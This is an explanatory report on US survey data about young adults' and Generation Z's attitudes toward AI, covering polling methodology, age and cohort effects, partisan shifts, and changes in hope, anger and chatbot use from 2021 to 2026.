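# Young people's attitudes toward AI: job fears, dislike of AI-generated content, and the gap between technologists and the public

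## How opinion about AI is measured and who counts as young

Young adults in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) more than older people do, and they are also more likely to expect harm from it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among those aged 18 to 29, 66% said they use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% in the older group.

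The amount of use does not explain this. Adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots nearly as much as the under-30s (61%), and about as many use them daily, but only 39% expected AI to be bad for society. Nearly all the evidence on the puzzle comes from surveys, and how unusual young people look depends on how the pollster recruited them and on the exact question.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

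A pollster draws a probability sample at random, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how Pew Research Center does this. Pew mails invitations to home addresses picked at random from a Postal Service list and asks for the adult in each household with the next birthday. Those who agree join a standing panel. For a survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew invited 4,069 panel members and 3,488 answered, most online and 126 by telephone.

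The survey's 86% response rate counts only people already on Pew's panel. About 12% of the people Pew approaches answer the recruitment survey, 74% of those agree to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

Pollsters usually correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting the responses. Adults under 30 made up 16% of the June respondents but are roughly a fifth of American adults, so each of them counts, on average, as about 1.2 people. Pew also weights by education, race, party, 2024 vote and frequency of internet use. It had invited extra Asian adults to measure their views more precisely, and weighted them back down to their true share. Weighting cannot correct for differences in traits nobody has measured. If people who distrust technology also tend to throw away letters from pollsters,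 whatever their age or schooling, the published figures for worry will be too low.

The margin of error covers only chance variation between samples. At the 95% level, about 19 samples in 20 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample and a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That comes to 1.7 points for 3,488 people. Pew's published margin is 1.8 because weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others'. For the 569 respondents under 30, the formula gives 4.1 points, and Pew Research Center (2026) puts the margin at 4.7. Because of the square root, halving the margin for this group would take four times as many young people.

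Margins of error matter when comparing age groups. In the June survey, 55% of adults under 30 felt more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Allowing for chance, the true share is between 50% and 60%. The difference between two groups has a wider margin than either group's figure because both figures can be off. This margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Among people aged 50 to 64, 47% were more concerned than excited. The 8-point difference between them and the under-30s has a margin of about 5.9 points, so it is probably real. The 4-point difference between the under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 could easily be due to chance.

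Many polls in the news use a cheaper method, the opt-in online panel. People sign themselves up, often through an advertisement that promises a reward, and some rush through the questions without reading them. In December 2023 a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. That result was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as the politics site Good Authority notes. Pew Research Center examined the case in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Its own estimate for the same age group was about 3%, UnHerd reported.

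Bogus answers in opt-in polls distort the results for young adults most. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one of four such traps. Those 18% were especially likely to give their age as 18 to 29. Mercer thinks insincere respondents claim to be young, often falsely, and warns against concluding that young people answer badly. Opt-in polls may measure the opinion of all adults together well enough, as Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, but their figures for young adults and for rare behaviour have been wrong.

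Bogus respondents might partly explain why polls disagree about young people's views of AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on a YouGov survey in May, reports that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. Draeger's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another YouGov poll, in which 22% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to be good for the economy, against 17% of all adults. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll with random dialling, found that 81% of the youngest adults expected fewer job opportunities, against 70% overall. Bogus respondents lean toward positive answers, so they would push the YouGov figures in the direction observed. But they cannot fully explain the disagreement,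 because Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, also found adults under 30 slightly less likely than the public at large to predict job losses (75% against 79%). Good polls differ too much on this point for any one of them to settle how young people compare with other adults.

### What the question asks

Polls about AI measure several different things that headlines often conflate. A person can use a chatbot daily, feel uneasy about AI, expect it to damage society and still think it will be good for her.

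| Subject of the question | Youngest adults | All adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling: more concerned than excited | 55% | 52% | McClain and Park, June 2026 |
| Effect on society over 20 years: negative | 48% | 40% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Effect on oneself over 20 years: negative | 37% | 31% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Use: ever uses AI chatbots | 66% | 49% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
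| Regulation: government is not doing enough | 78% | 74% | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |

The youngest adults are those aged 18 to 29 in the Pew rows and those born from 1997 to 2008 in the Quinnipiac row. AI use varies far more by age than anything else in the table does. Support for regulation is high at nearly every age and has little to do with being young. In Quinnipiac's second release on the subject, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies.

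Some of the differences are also inflated because older people are more likely to say they are "not sure". In Pew's February survey, 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of the under-30s. When asked about the effect on themselves, 29% of the older group and 12% of the younger were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected harm to society, which is still a clear difference. For harm to themselves, the figures were 42% and 39%. Much of the apparent difference in personal pessimism between the youngest and the oldest therefore comes from older people being more likely to say they are unsure.

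Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes a question this report cites often, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew swaps the order of the first two answers between respondents, because some people favour whichever answer comes first, and always puts the "equally" answer last. The wording has changed once. The 2021 version opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The results for 2021 and 2022 were almost identical (37% and 38% more concerned than excited), so the change probably had little effect on the answers.

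Pew asks respondents to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. Quinnipiac asks about each separately, and 80% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned while 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. Among the youngest adults, 78% were concerned, about the same as everyone else. Gallup goes further in its survey of Generation Z, asking separately about emotions such as hope and anger.

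The answer options a poll offers can shift its results, as two polls from spring 2026 show. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, with no option in between. Some 55% chose more harm, 34% chose more good, and 11% gave no opinion. In May, Gallup asked 3,270 adults a similar question but also let them answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good (Gallup, 2026). Of these, 52% chose equal amounts, 39% chose more harm, and 9% chose more good.

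So a journalist could write that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, or that most do not, and cite a respectable poll either way. The two questions also differ in that Gallup asked about society in general, which may explain some of the shift. Clearer Thinking showed the effect of a middle option more cleanly with a question on military spending. It randomly assigned half its participants a version that included "about right", which 42.8% of them chose, and a version that made them pick a side to the other half.

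Wording also affects the comparison between ages. On Quinnipiac's question, 55% of the youngest adults expected more harm than good, the same share as the public overall. On Gallup's, 47% of adults under 30 chose more harm, 8 points above the national figure. This is possibly because older people with mild doubts choose the middle answer when there is one, as on Gallup's question, and choose harm when there isn't.

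### Ages, years and generations

Pollsters define "young" differently. Pew and the Gallup survey just described both report on ages 18 to 29. Gallup's separate survey of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2012) covered ages 14 to 29 in 2026, so it included schoolchildren, who have not yet started careers. Quinnipiac polls only adults, so its Generation Z covers people born from 1997 to 2008. Other surveys group everyone from 18 to 34, which puts first-year students alongside people who have worked for a decade.

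An age group and a generation also change differently over time. Generation Z is the same people as they get older. The group aged 18 to 29 loses its oldest members every year and gains new 18-year-olds. Its average opinion can therefore change because members change their views, the oldest leave, or new people join.

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as starting to worry about AI when first looking for work. A period effect is a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT appeared, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every one of Pew's four age groups, which is consistent with a period effect. A group's opinion can also shift through cohort replacement, when the people who enter the group think differently from those who leave,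 even if nobody changes their mind.

Between 2021 and 2026, the share of under-30s more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%, which is too much for replacement alone to explain. The band covers 12 years of age, and people aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for an adult survey in 2021, so about five-twelfths of the group was new. If the other seven-twelfths had stayed at 31%, then 89% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the average to 55%. No age group in Pew's series has exceeded 61%, so many people who were already adults in 2021 must have grown more worried.

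A single survey cannot even partly separate the effects of age from those of generation. A 20-year-old in 2026 is young and also belongs to a generation that first encountered chatbots at school, and either could explain their views on AI.

### Three meanings of polarisation

Writers on AI and public opinion often say that views are polarising, and they may mean any of three things. In the strictest sense, a population polarises when people move from the middle to both extremes. American opinion on AI has not polarised in this way. Between 2021 and 2026, the share giving the middle answer to Pew's question fell from 45% to 37%, but the share more excited than concerned also fell, from 18% to 9%, so opinion shifted towards concern. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 adults, likewise calls AI "not a polarized issue", though it finds that supporters of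 the two parties differ in how much they trust scientists to look after the public's interests.

Polarisation can also mean that two groups move apart, whatever happens within each. Measuring this requires asking the same question at two dates. Adults under 30 and those over 65 were 12 points apart on Pew's question in 2021 and 4 points apart in 2026, so by this measure the two age groups have moved closer together.

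In the third usage, the word means only that a gap is large. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 2024 Pew surveys in which 73% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. If the gap was just as wide five years earlier, experts and the public have long differed but have not polarised. To find out whether they are moving further apart, a pollster would have to ask the same kinds of people the same question again.

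## Pew's yearly question: how worry rose among adults under 30

In November 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried of the four age groups in Pew's surveys. By June 2026, more than half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only people aged 65 and over gave that answer more often. McClain and Park give the results by age for all six surveys, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the dates and national totals.

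| Answer (%) | Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Nov 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 |
| | Dec 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| | Aug 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 |
| | Aug 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 |
| | Jun 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| | Jun 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 |
| More excited than concerned | Nov 2021 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 18 |
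| | Dec 2022 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| | Aug 2023 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| | Aug 2024 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| | Jun 2025 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| | Jun 2026 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

Nearly everyone else felt equally concerned and excited. In 2021, more young adults already leaned towards concern (31%) than towards excitement (25%), but the gap was only 6 points, compared with 32 points among people aged 65 and over. By 2026 the gap among under-30s had grown to 44 points, wider than in either of the middle age groups.

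Concern among adults under 30 rose by 24 points, while excitement fell by 14 and the middle answer fell by about 10. These are net changes, so some people may have moved from excitement to concern while others only moved into or out of the middle.

### Two rises, one of them confined to the young

The first rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023 and occurred in every age group. From 2021 to 2023, concern grew by 11 points among adults under 30, 14 points among those aged 30 to 49, and 18 points in each of the two older groups. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but the change over those three years differed by age. Concern rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and 3 points among those aged 30 to 49, while it fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 and 2 points among the oldest adults.

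All of the second rise among the under-30s came after August 2024, in two increases of 8 points each. The margin of error for the under-30s was 4.7 points in June 2026. If the 2025 margin was about 4.3 points, as in another Pew survey of similar size, the margin for the change from 2025 to 2026 is about 6.4 points. Each increase is therefore probably real, and the combined 16-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. The small dips in 2022 and 2024 could easily be chance.

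In the first five surveys, concern rose with age. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups widened from 12 points in 2021 to 20 in 2024, because older people reacted more strongly in the months after ChatGPT appeared. It then shrank to 9 points in 2025 and 4 in 2026. But in the latest survey, people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned of the four age groups.

That group's fall in concern from 59% to 47% is harder to explain than the rise among the young, and McClain and Park don't explain it. Most of the shift was to the middle answer, since the share more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%. People who turned 50 after August 2023 came from a younger group in which 48% were concerned, so their arrival would have lowered the older group's share by about 2 points. That leaves about 10 points for changes of mind.

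Pew's panel surveys also ran entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, but now include a few telephone interviews. These made up under 4% of the June 2026 sample, and the second rise in worry among adults under 30 happened entirely after the switch.

### Could new 18-year-olds explain the rise?

If cohort replacement were the whole explanation, about 89% of the people who have joined the age group since 2021 would have to be more concerned than excited. That is the value of *x* in

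55 = (7/12 × 31) + (5/12 × *x*).

The calculation assumes that all year-groups are the same size and that those who stayed in the age band had average levels of concern in 2021. It also rounds up the interval between the two surveys, which was about 4.6 years. Using that figure raises the required share to 93%.

The assumption about average concern matters more. The people who have since left the age group were in their late twenties in 2021 and may have been less concerned than the younger members. If only 20% of them were more concerned than excited in 2021, 39% of those still in the group would have been, and 78% of the newcomers would have to be. Sampling error could also lower the required share. If the 2021 figure was 4.7 points too low and the 2026 figure 4.7 points too high, the required share would be 71%, still well above the 61% that people aged 65 and over reached in 2023, the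 highest figure for any age group in the series.

Changes in who is under 30 have even less effect over a shorter period. Between August 2024 and June 2026, concern among adults under 30 rose 16 points, from 39% to 55%, while slightly under two of the twelve year-groups changed. Even if nobody who left had been concerned and every newcomer was, the share would have risen by only 15.5 points.

Many young adults therefore changed their minds. If 61% of the newcomers to the under-30 group were concerned in 2026, then about 51% of those who had been in it since 2021 must have been concerned too, up from 31%. The current ages of the 2021 group also suggest that its members grew more concerned. They were roughly 23 to 34 in June 2026, so some were still in the under-30 group, where 55% were concerned, and the rest were in the next age group, where 51% were.

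McClain and Park report only the averages, but Pew could check this directly. Some members of its panel have presumably answered the question in more than one year, and their answers would show whose views changed and when.

### Expected harm and chatbot use

Each year Pew asks how people feel about AI now. In February 2026 it also asked two questions about the effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years, one about society and one about them personally. The answers ranged from very positive to very negative, with "equally positive and negative" in the middle and a separate "not sure" option. Pew Research Center (2026) lists no earlier results for these two questions, so they cannot show a trend.

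*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers by age, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives those for the other groups in the table below. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" answers.

| Group (%) | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Oneself: negative | Oneself: positive | Uses chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
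| All adults | 40 | 16 | 13 | 31 | 23 | 49 |
| Ages 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 37 | 20 | 66 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 30 | 26 | 61 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 24 | 42 |
| 65+ | 35 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 17 | 23 |
| Men | 36 | 22 | 12 | 27 | 29 | 50 |
| Women | 43 | 11 | 15 | 33 | 17 | 47 |
| White | 43 | 15 | 12 | 33 | 21 | 46 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 23 | 49 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 18 | 26 | 20 | 49 |
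| Asian | 24 | 30 | 8 | 20 | 41 | 70 |
| Lower income | 40 | 14 | 19 | 32 | 17 | 41 |
| Middle income | 42 | 16 | 11 | 32 | 22 | 49 |
| Upper income | 33 | 23 | 8 | 24 | 34 | 66 |
| Republicans | 37 | 19 | 12 | 29 | 25 | 49 |
| Democrats | 43 | 14 | 13 | 33 | 21 | 50 |

Each party includes independents who lean towards it, and the figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only.

People aged 65 and over are the most concerned age group on the yearly question, but the least likely age group in this table to expect harm to society. Part of the reason is that the yearly question has no "not sure" option, so older people with no firm view have to choose one of the three answers or skip the question, and hardly anyone skips it. In February, many older people chose "not sure". Looking 20 years ahead is also different at 75 than at 25, which may explain why so many older people would not guess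 how AI will affect their own lives.

Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society. The gap between them and people aged 30 to 49 is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. They are nearly as likely as older adults to expect AI to do good (14%, against 15% to 18% in the other age groups). In every age group, between 61% and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly.

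Chatbot use tends to go with optimism in the other groups, but not among adults under 30. Asian adults and people in upper-income families are among the heaviest users in the table and the least likely to expect harm to society. Adults under 30 use chatbots about as much as these two groups but are the most pessimistic group. Heavy users in the other groups may be more hopeful because of the tools themselves or because of the sort of person who takes them up.

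Changes over time also show no simple link between use and concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people aged 30 to 49 using chatbots rose from 41% to 61%, while their concern grew by only 4 points. Among those aged 50 to 64, use rose from 25% to 42% and concern fell by 9 points. Use grew less among the under-30s, from 55% to 66%, but their concern grew by far the most. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one, so the true increases in use were probably somewhat larger.

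Young people's worry about AI is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with it. In February, 31% of all under-30s, or nearly half of those who use chatbots, felt extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. About a quarter of users aged 65 and over felt the same. The under-30s have also heard more about AI than any older age group. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that the share of under-30s who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in June 2025. In February 2026, after a small change to the question, it was 61%. News about AI may well have contributed to the earlier increase in concern, but awareness had stopped growing by the time of the latest jump. Also, among adults of all ages, those who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect it to harm society as those who had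 heard a little (39% and 41%).

Some of young people's fears are about how AI affects its users. In the June 2025 survey, 57% of adults under 30 were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also more likely to expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (58%, compared with 40% of the oldest group), with a similar gap on creative thinking. Kennedy and colleagues note that older people were again more often unsure, so these gaps are somewhat inflated. Across all ages, the most common reason people gave for rating the risks of AI as high was a loss of human skills and connections.

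Yet young adults are also the most likely to turn to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. One in five did so in February 2026, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over. Some of them may be worried by their own habits or their friends', but the published percentages do not show whether the people who use chatbots this way are the same people who worry.

As general concern grew, the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026.

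### Gender, race and education

In the February table, adults under 30 are more pessimistic about society (48%) than any gender, racial, income or party group. The highest figure among those groups is 43%, for women, White adults and Democrats. None of these traits alone would bring young adults to 48%, even if all of them had it. A combination of traits could do more, but young Americans are less likely to be White than older ones, which should make them slightly less pessimistic.

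Men and women differ most in whether they expect AI to do good, while age groups differ mostly in whether they expect harm. Women are 7 points more likely than men to expect harm to society and half as likely to expect good (11% against 22%). Leaving out people who were unsure widens the gender gap, because women were unsure more often. Among those who gave an opinion on the effect on themselves, about 42% of women and 32% of men expected harm, a larger gap than the difference of about 3 points between the youngest and oldest adults.

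Women's views of AI have stayed more negative than men's even as their use has nearly caught up. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 28% of women and 39% of men used chatbots in 2024, compared with 47% and 50% in 2026. Men are still more likely to use them daily (27% to 20%) and to find that chatbots make them productive (35% to 25%), while women are more likely to think AI is advancing too quickly (68% to 58%). Pew found the same general pattern in its surveys of teenagers and of AI experts.

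Asian adults are the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expect AI to be good for them than bad (41% to 20%), and 47% use chatbots every day, about twice the national share. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* that the pattern remains after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so Asian Americans being younger or better educated on average does not fully explain it.

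The other differences by race are smaller. White adults are 7 or 8 points more likely than Hispanic and Black adults to expect harm to society, but they are also less often unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of White adults, 44% of Hispanic adults and 43% of Black adults expect harm. The margins of error for the two smaller groups are 4 to 5 points, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

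Education affects how much people use and accept AI more visibly than it affects their overall feelings about it. In June 2025, 46% of people with a postgraduate degree said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with no more than a high school diploma. In the more educated group, 85% thought AI should have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% in the less educated group. But majorities at every level of education thought AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Kennedy and colleagues also found that concern about AI far exceeded excitement across demographic groups.

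The February tables break opinion down by income rather than education. Only upper-income families, which Pew defines as those earning more than about $155,600 a year for a household of three, stand apart. Among them, 34% expected AI to be good for them and 24% expected it to be bad. People with lower and middle incomes were equally likely to expect harm to themselves (32%), though those with lower incomes were less likely to expect any benefit. Few young adults have high incomes of their own, which could make them somewhat gloomier than the average adult. But income can't fully explain why 48% of them expected AI to be bad for society, since only 40% of lower-income adults and 42% of middle-income adults did.

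### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2023, concern had grown to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Democrats' concern then kept rising while Republicans' fell, and by June 2025 they were level at 51% and 50%. Over the four years, concern rose by 20 points among Democrats and only about 4 among Republicans.

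McClain and Park give the June 2026 answers by age but not by party. The February survey suggests that Democrats may now be more worried than Republicans. They were 6 points more likely to expect harm to society, a difference about twice its margin of error, and 4 points more likely to expect harm to themselves. In an Axios-Harris poll described by The Washington Times (2026), 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt career opportunities and wages. But neither survey asked the yearly question, and Democrats could be more pessimistic about the next 20 years without being more concerned today.

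Trust has shifted more sharply than expectations. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found that this had fallen to 61% of Republicans and risen to 74% of Democrats. This is probably mostly because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. But a gap also opened over AI companies, which no party runs. Republicans and Democrats distrusted them about equally in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

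Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to think it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, by 54% to 34% in June 2026. Young adults are again closer to Democrats. Pew Research Center found that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call American leadership extremely or very important.

Younger voters lean Democratic, but the change in the parties can explain only a small part of the latest rise in concern among the young. Between August 2024 and June 2026, concern grew by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 1 point among all adults. If the parties were equal in size nationally, 60% of young adults leaned Democratic, and party alone determined how much people's views changed, concern would have had to rise by 76 points among Democrats and fall by 74 among Republicans to produce those figures. Changes of that size are impossible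 because about half of each party was already concerned in June 2025. Concern must therefore have risen more among young people than among older people in the same party.

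## Gallup's survey of Generation Z: steady use, less hope, more anger

Gallup has twice surveyed Generation Z about AI, asking about each emotion separately. Its surveys include those still at school, whereas Pew's yearly question excludes anyone under 18. Between March 2025 and early March 2026, excitement and hope fell sharply and anger rose, although young people used AI about as often as before.

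Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between 24 February and 4 March 2026. The 2025 figures come from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28. Gallup recruits its adult panel at random and reached the youngest respondents (695 people aged 14 to 18 in 2026) through parents on the panel. The margin of error was 2.4 percentage points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026, so a change between the two years has a margin of about 4.3 points.

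The Walton Family Foundation, which supports education projects, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology, sponsored the research. Both have an interest in how schools use AI. The report advises schools and employers to offer structured practice with AI, and the sponsors' interests could more easily have influenced that advice than the report's unflattering figures.

Both surveys cover the same birth years, so new people entering the group can't explain the change. The group's being a year older in 2026 probably made little difference. On one question about learning, adults in the 2026 survey were 9 points more negative than school students. The two groups are roughly eight years apart in average age, so a year of ageing would move the result by only about a point.

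### Feelings in 2025 and 2026

Gallup asked people how much they agreed that AI makes them feel each of several emotions. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| AI makes me... (%) | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | – | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | 41 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
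| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

In 2025, nearly as many young people were excited about AI as were anxious about it. In 2026, almost twice as many were anxious as excited, entirely because excitement had fallen. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are all at least twice the margin of error. Curiosity was the most common feeling in 2026, but Gallup has no earlier figure for it.

In 2025, 17% of Generation Z had both positive and negative feelings about AI, and 27% had none of the four feelings Gallup measured that year. A person could therefore stop being excited about AI without becoming angry about it.

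Other surveys found a similar change among young adults. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. McClain and Park found that concern also rose on Pew's question.

The reason more young people are angry is less clear. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher who worked on the report, offered a "working theory" in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). He suspects students close to finishing their education fear AI will take the jobs they have trained for. He also thinks learning about the harms of social media may have made this generation distrust AI.

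Young people may be angry about several things. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter article about Generation Z, quotes readers who complain about lost jobs, the water data centres use and damage to thinking. An 18-year-old in Ohio wrote, "I am mad at myself because I find myself using it too much". These readers chose to respond and are not a representative sample, but someone like her could use AI every day and still agree that it makes her angry.

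### Use stayed level

In 2026, 51% of Generation Z used AI at least weekly, including 22% who used it daily. The weekly figure was 4 points higher than in 2025, an increase that could be due to chance. Another 19% never used AI, compared with 21% the year before.

Students do seem to have used AI more for homework. The research organisation RAND surveyed middle school, high school and college students for *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), and the share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, 2026). Gallup asked how often people used AI in daily life and included people who had left education. Someone who tries a chatbot on a few assignments would raise RAND's figure but not Gallup's weekly one.

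### The angriest people are mostly not the heaviest users

People who never use AI are about three times as likely as daily users to be angry about it, and only a tenth as likely to be excited. This helps explain why young adults use AI so much and think so badly of it, since the heavy users and the angry people are largely different people. Only about 4% of the generation both use AI daily and are angry about it (22% use it daily, and 18% of those are angry).

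Non-users account for only about 11 of the 31 percentage points of anger, and daily users for about 4. The other 16 or so come from people who use AI between weekly and once every few months, which implies that about a quarter of that group is angry.

Even among daily users of AI, excitement fell by 18 points, from about 62% to 44%, and hope fell by 11. About 350 daily users took part in 2026, so the change in excitement has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 points. The fall in excitement is therefore very likely real, but the fall in hope only just exceeds its margin. Among non-users, excitement fell from about 10% to 4%. The overall figures imply that excitement among people who use AI less than daily fell from about 37% to 19%, also a drop of 18 points.

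Daily users in 2026 were not all the same people as in 2025, so some of the fall in excitement could come from less enthusiastic people joining the group. The group's net growth is too small to explain the whole fall. If the original daily users had stayed as excited and the additional ones had felt no excitement, 54% of the group would still have been excited. But some enthusiasts may have cut back while reluctant students and workers took up daily use, and two separate surveys cannot show how often that happened.

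Hrynowski told The 74 that the heaviest users "are more angry" than a year earlier, but the report he worked on describes daily users' anger and anxiety as statistically similar in both years. The survey included so few daily users that it could have missed a rise of up to about 7 points. If their anger stayed at 18%, anger among everyone else must have risen from about 23% to 35%. Daily users mostly lost enthusiasm over the year, while people who use AI less also grew angrier.

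### Does using AI improve people's opinion of it?

Gallup acknowledged in 2025 that it could not tell whether seeing benefits in AI leads people to use it or the reverse. Something else could also affect both how much people use AI and what they think of it. For instance, a teenager whose parents often use AI is more likely to use it often, and may also pick up their opinions.

This pattern is common. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students at several institutions, found that high school students who used generative AI more for working with text were also more excited about it. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. College students who used AI more for programming were slightly less likely to be sceptical or worried. But the study again compared people who had chosen how much to use AI.

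An experiment can separate the explanations by deciding at random who uses AI. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. The ChatGPT group became more likely to see AI as good for themselves and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs to technology.

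Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) found a narrower effect in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. In April 2023, they randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot. The conversation reduced fear of that chatbot and of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine, but did not change how hopeful people were about AI's potential for society.

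Using AI could therefore cause some of the gap between users and non-users. But both experiments tested only brief contact with 2023 chatbots, and Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had ChatGPT accounts. Neither experiment shows how someone who now refuses to use AI would feel after a year of using it for school or work. Brief contact is also unlikely to explain a 41-point difference in anger.

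Young people's feelings about AI got worse even though they had another year of experience with it and the share of school students who could reach AI tools from school computers rose from 36% to 49%. This also counts against the idea that people simply warm to AI as they get used to it. Use may still improve opinion, but if so, something else more than offset the improvement.

Hrynowski said in an interview with Walsh (2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*) that students become less anxious and angry when a trusted adult, such as a teacher, shows them good ways to use AI. That is plausible, but schools with helpful teachers may differ in other ways, and students who already like AI may be more receptive to the guidance. Randomly choosing which classes receive this guidance would be a better test.

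### Worries about learning and thinking

Fewer members of Generation Z now believe in some of the benefits of AI. The table shows the share who hold each belief. Two of the 2026 figures come from The 74's account of the survey.

| Belief (%) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools can help me work faster | 66 | 56 |
| AI tools can help me learn faster | 53 | 46 |
| AI will help me find accurate information | 43 | 37 |
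| AI will help me come up with new ideas | 42 | 31 |
| AI will hurt my ability to come up with new ideas | 36 | 38 |
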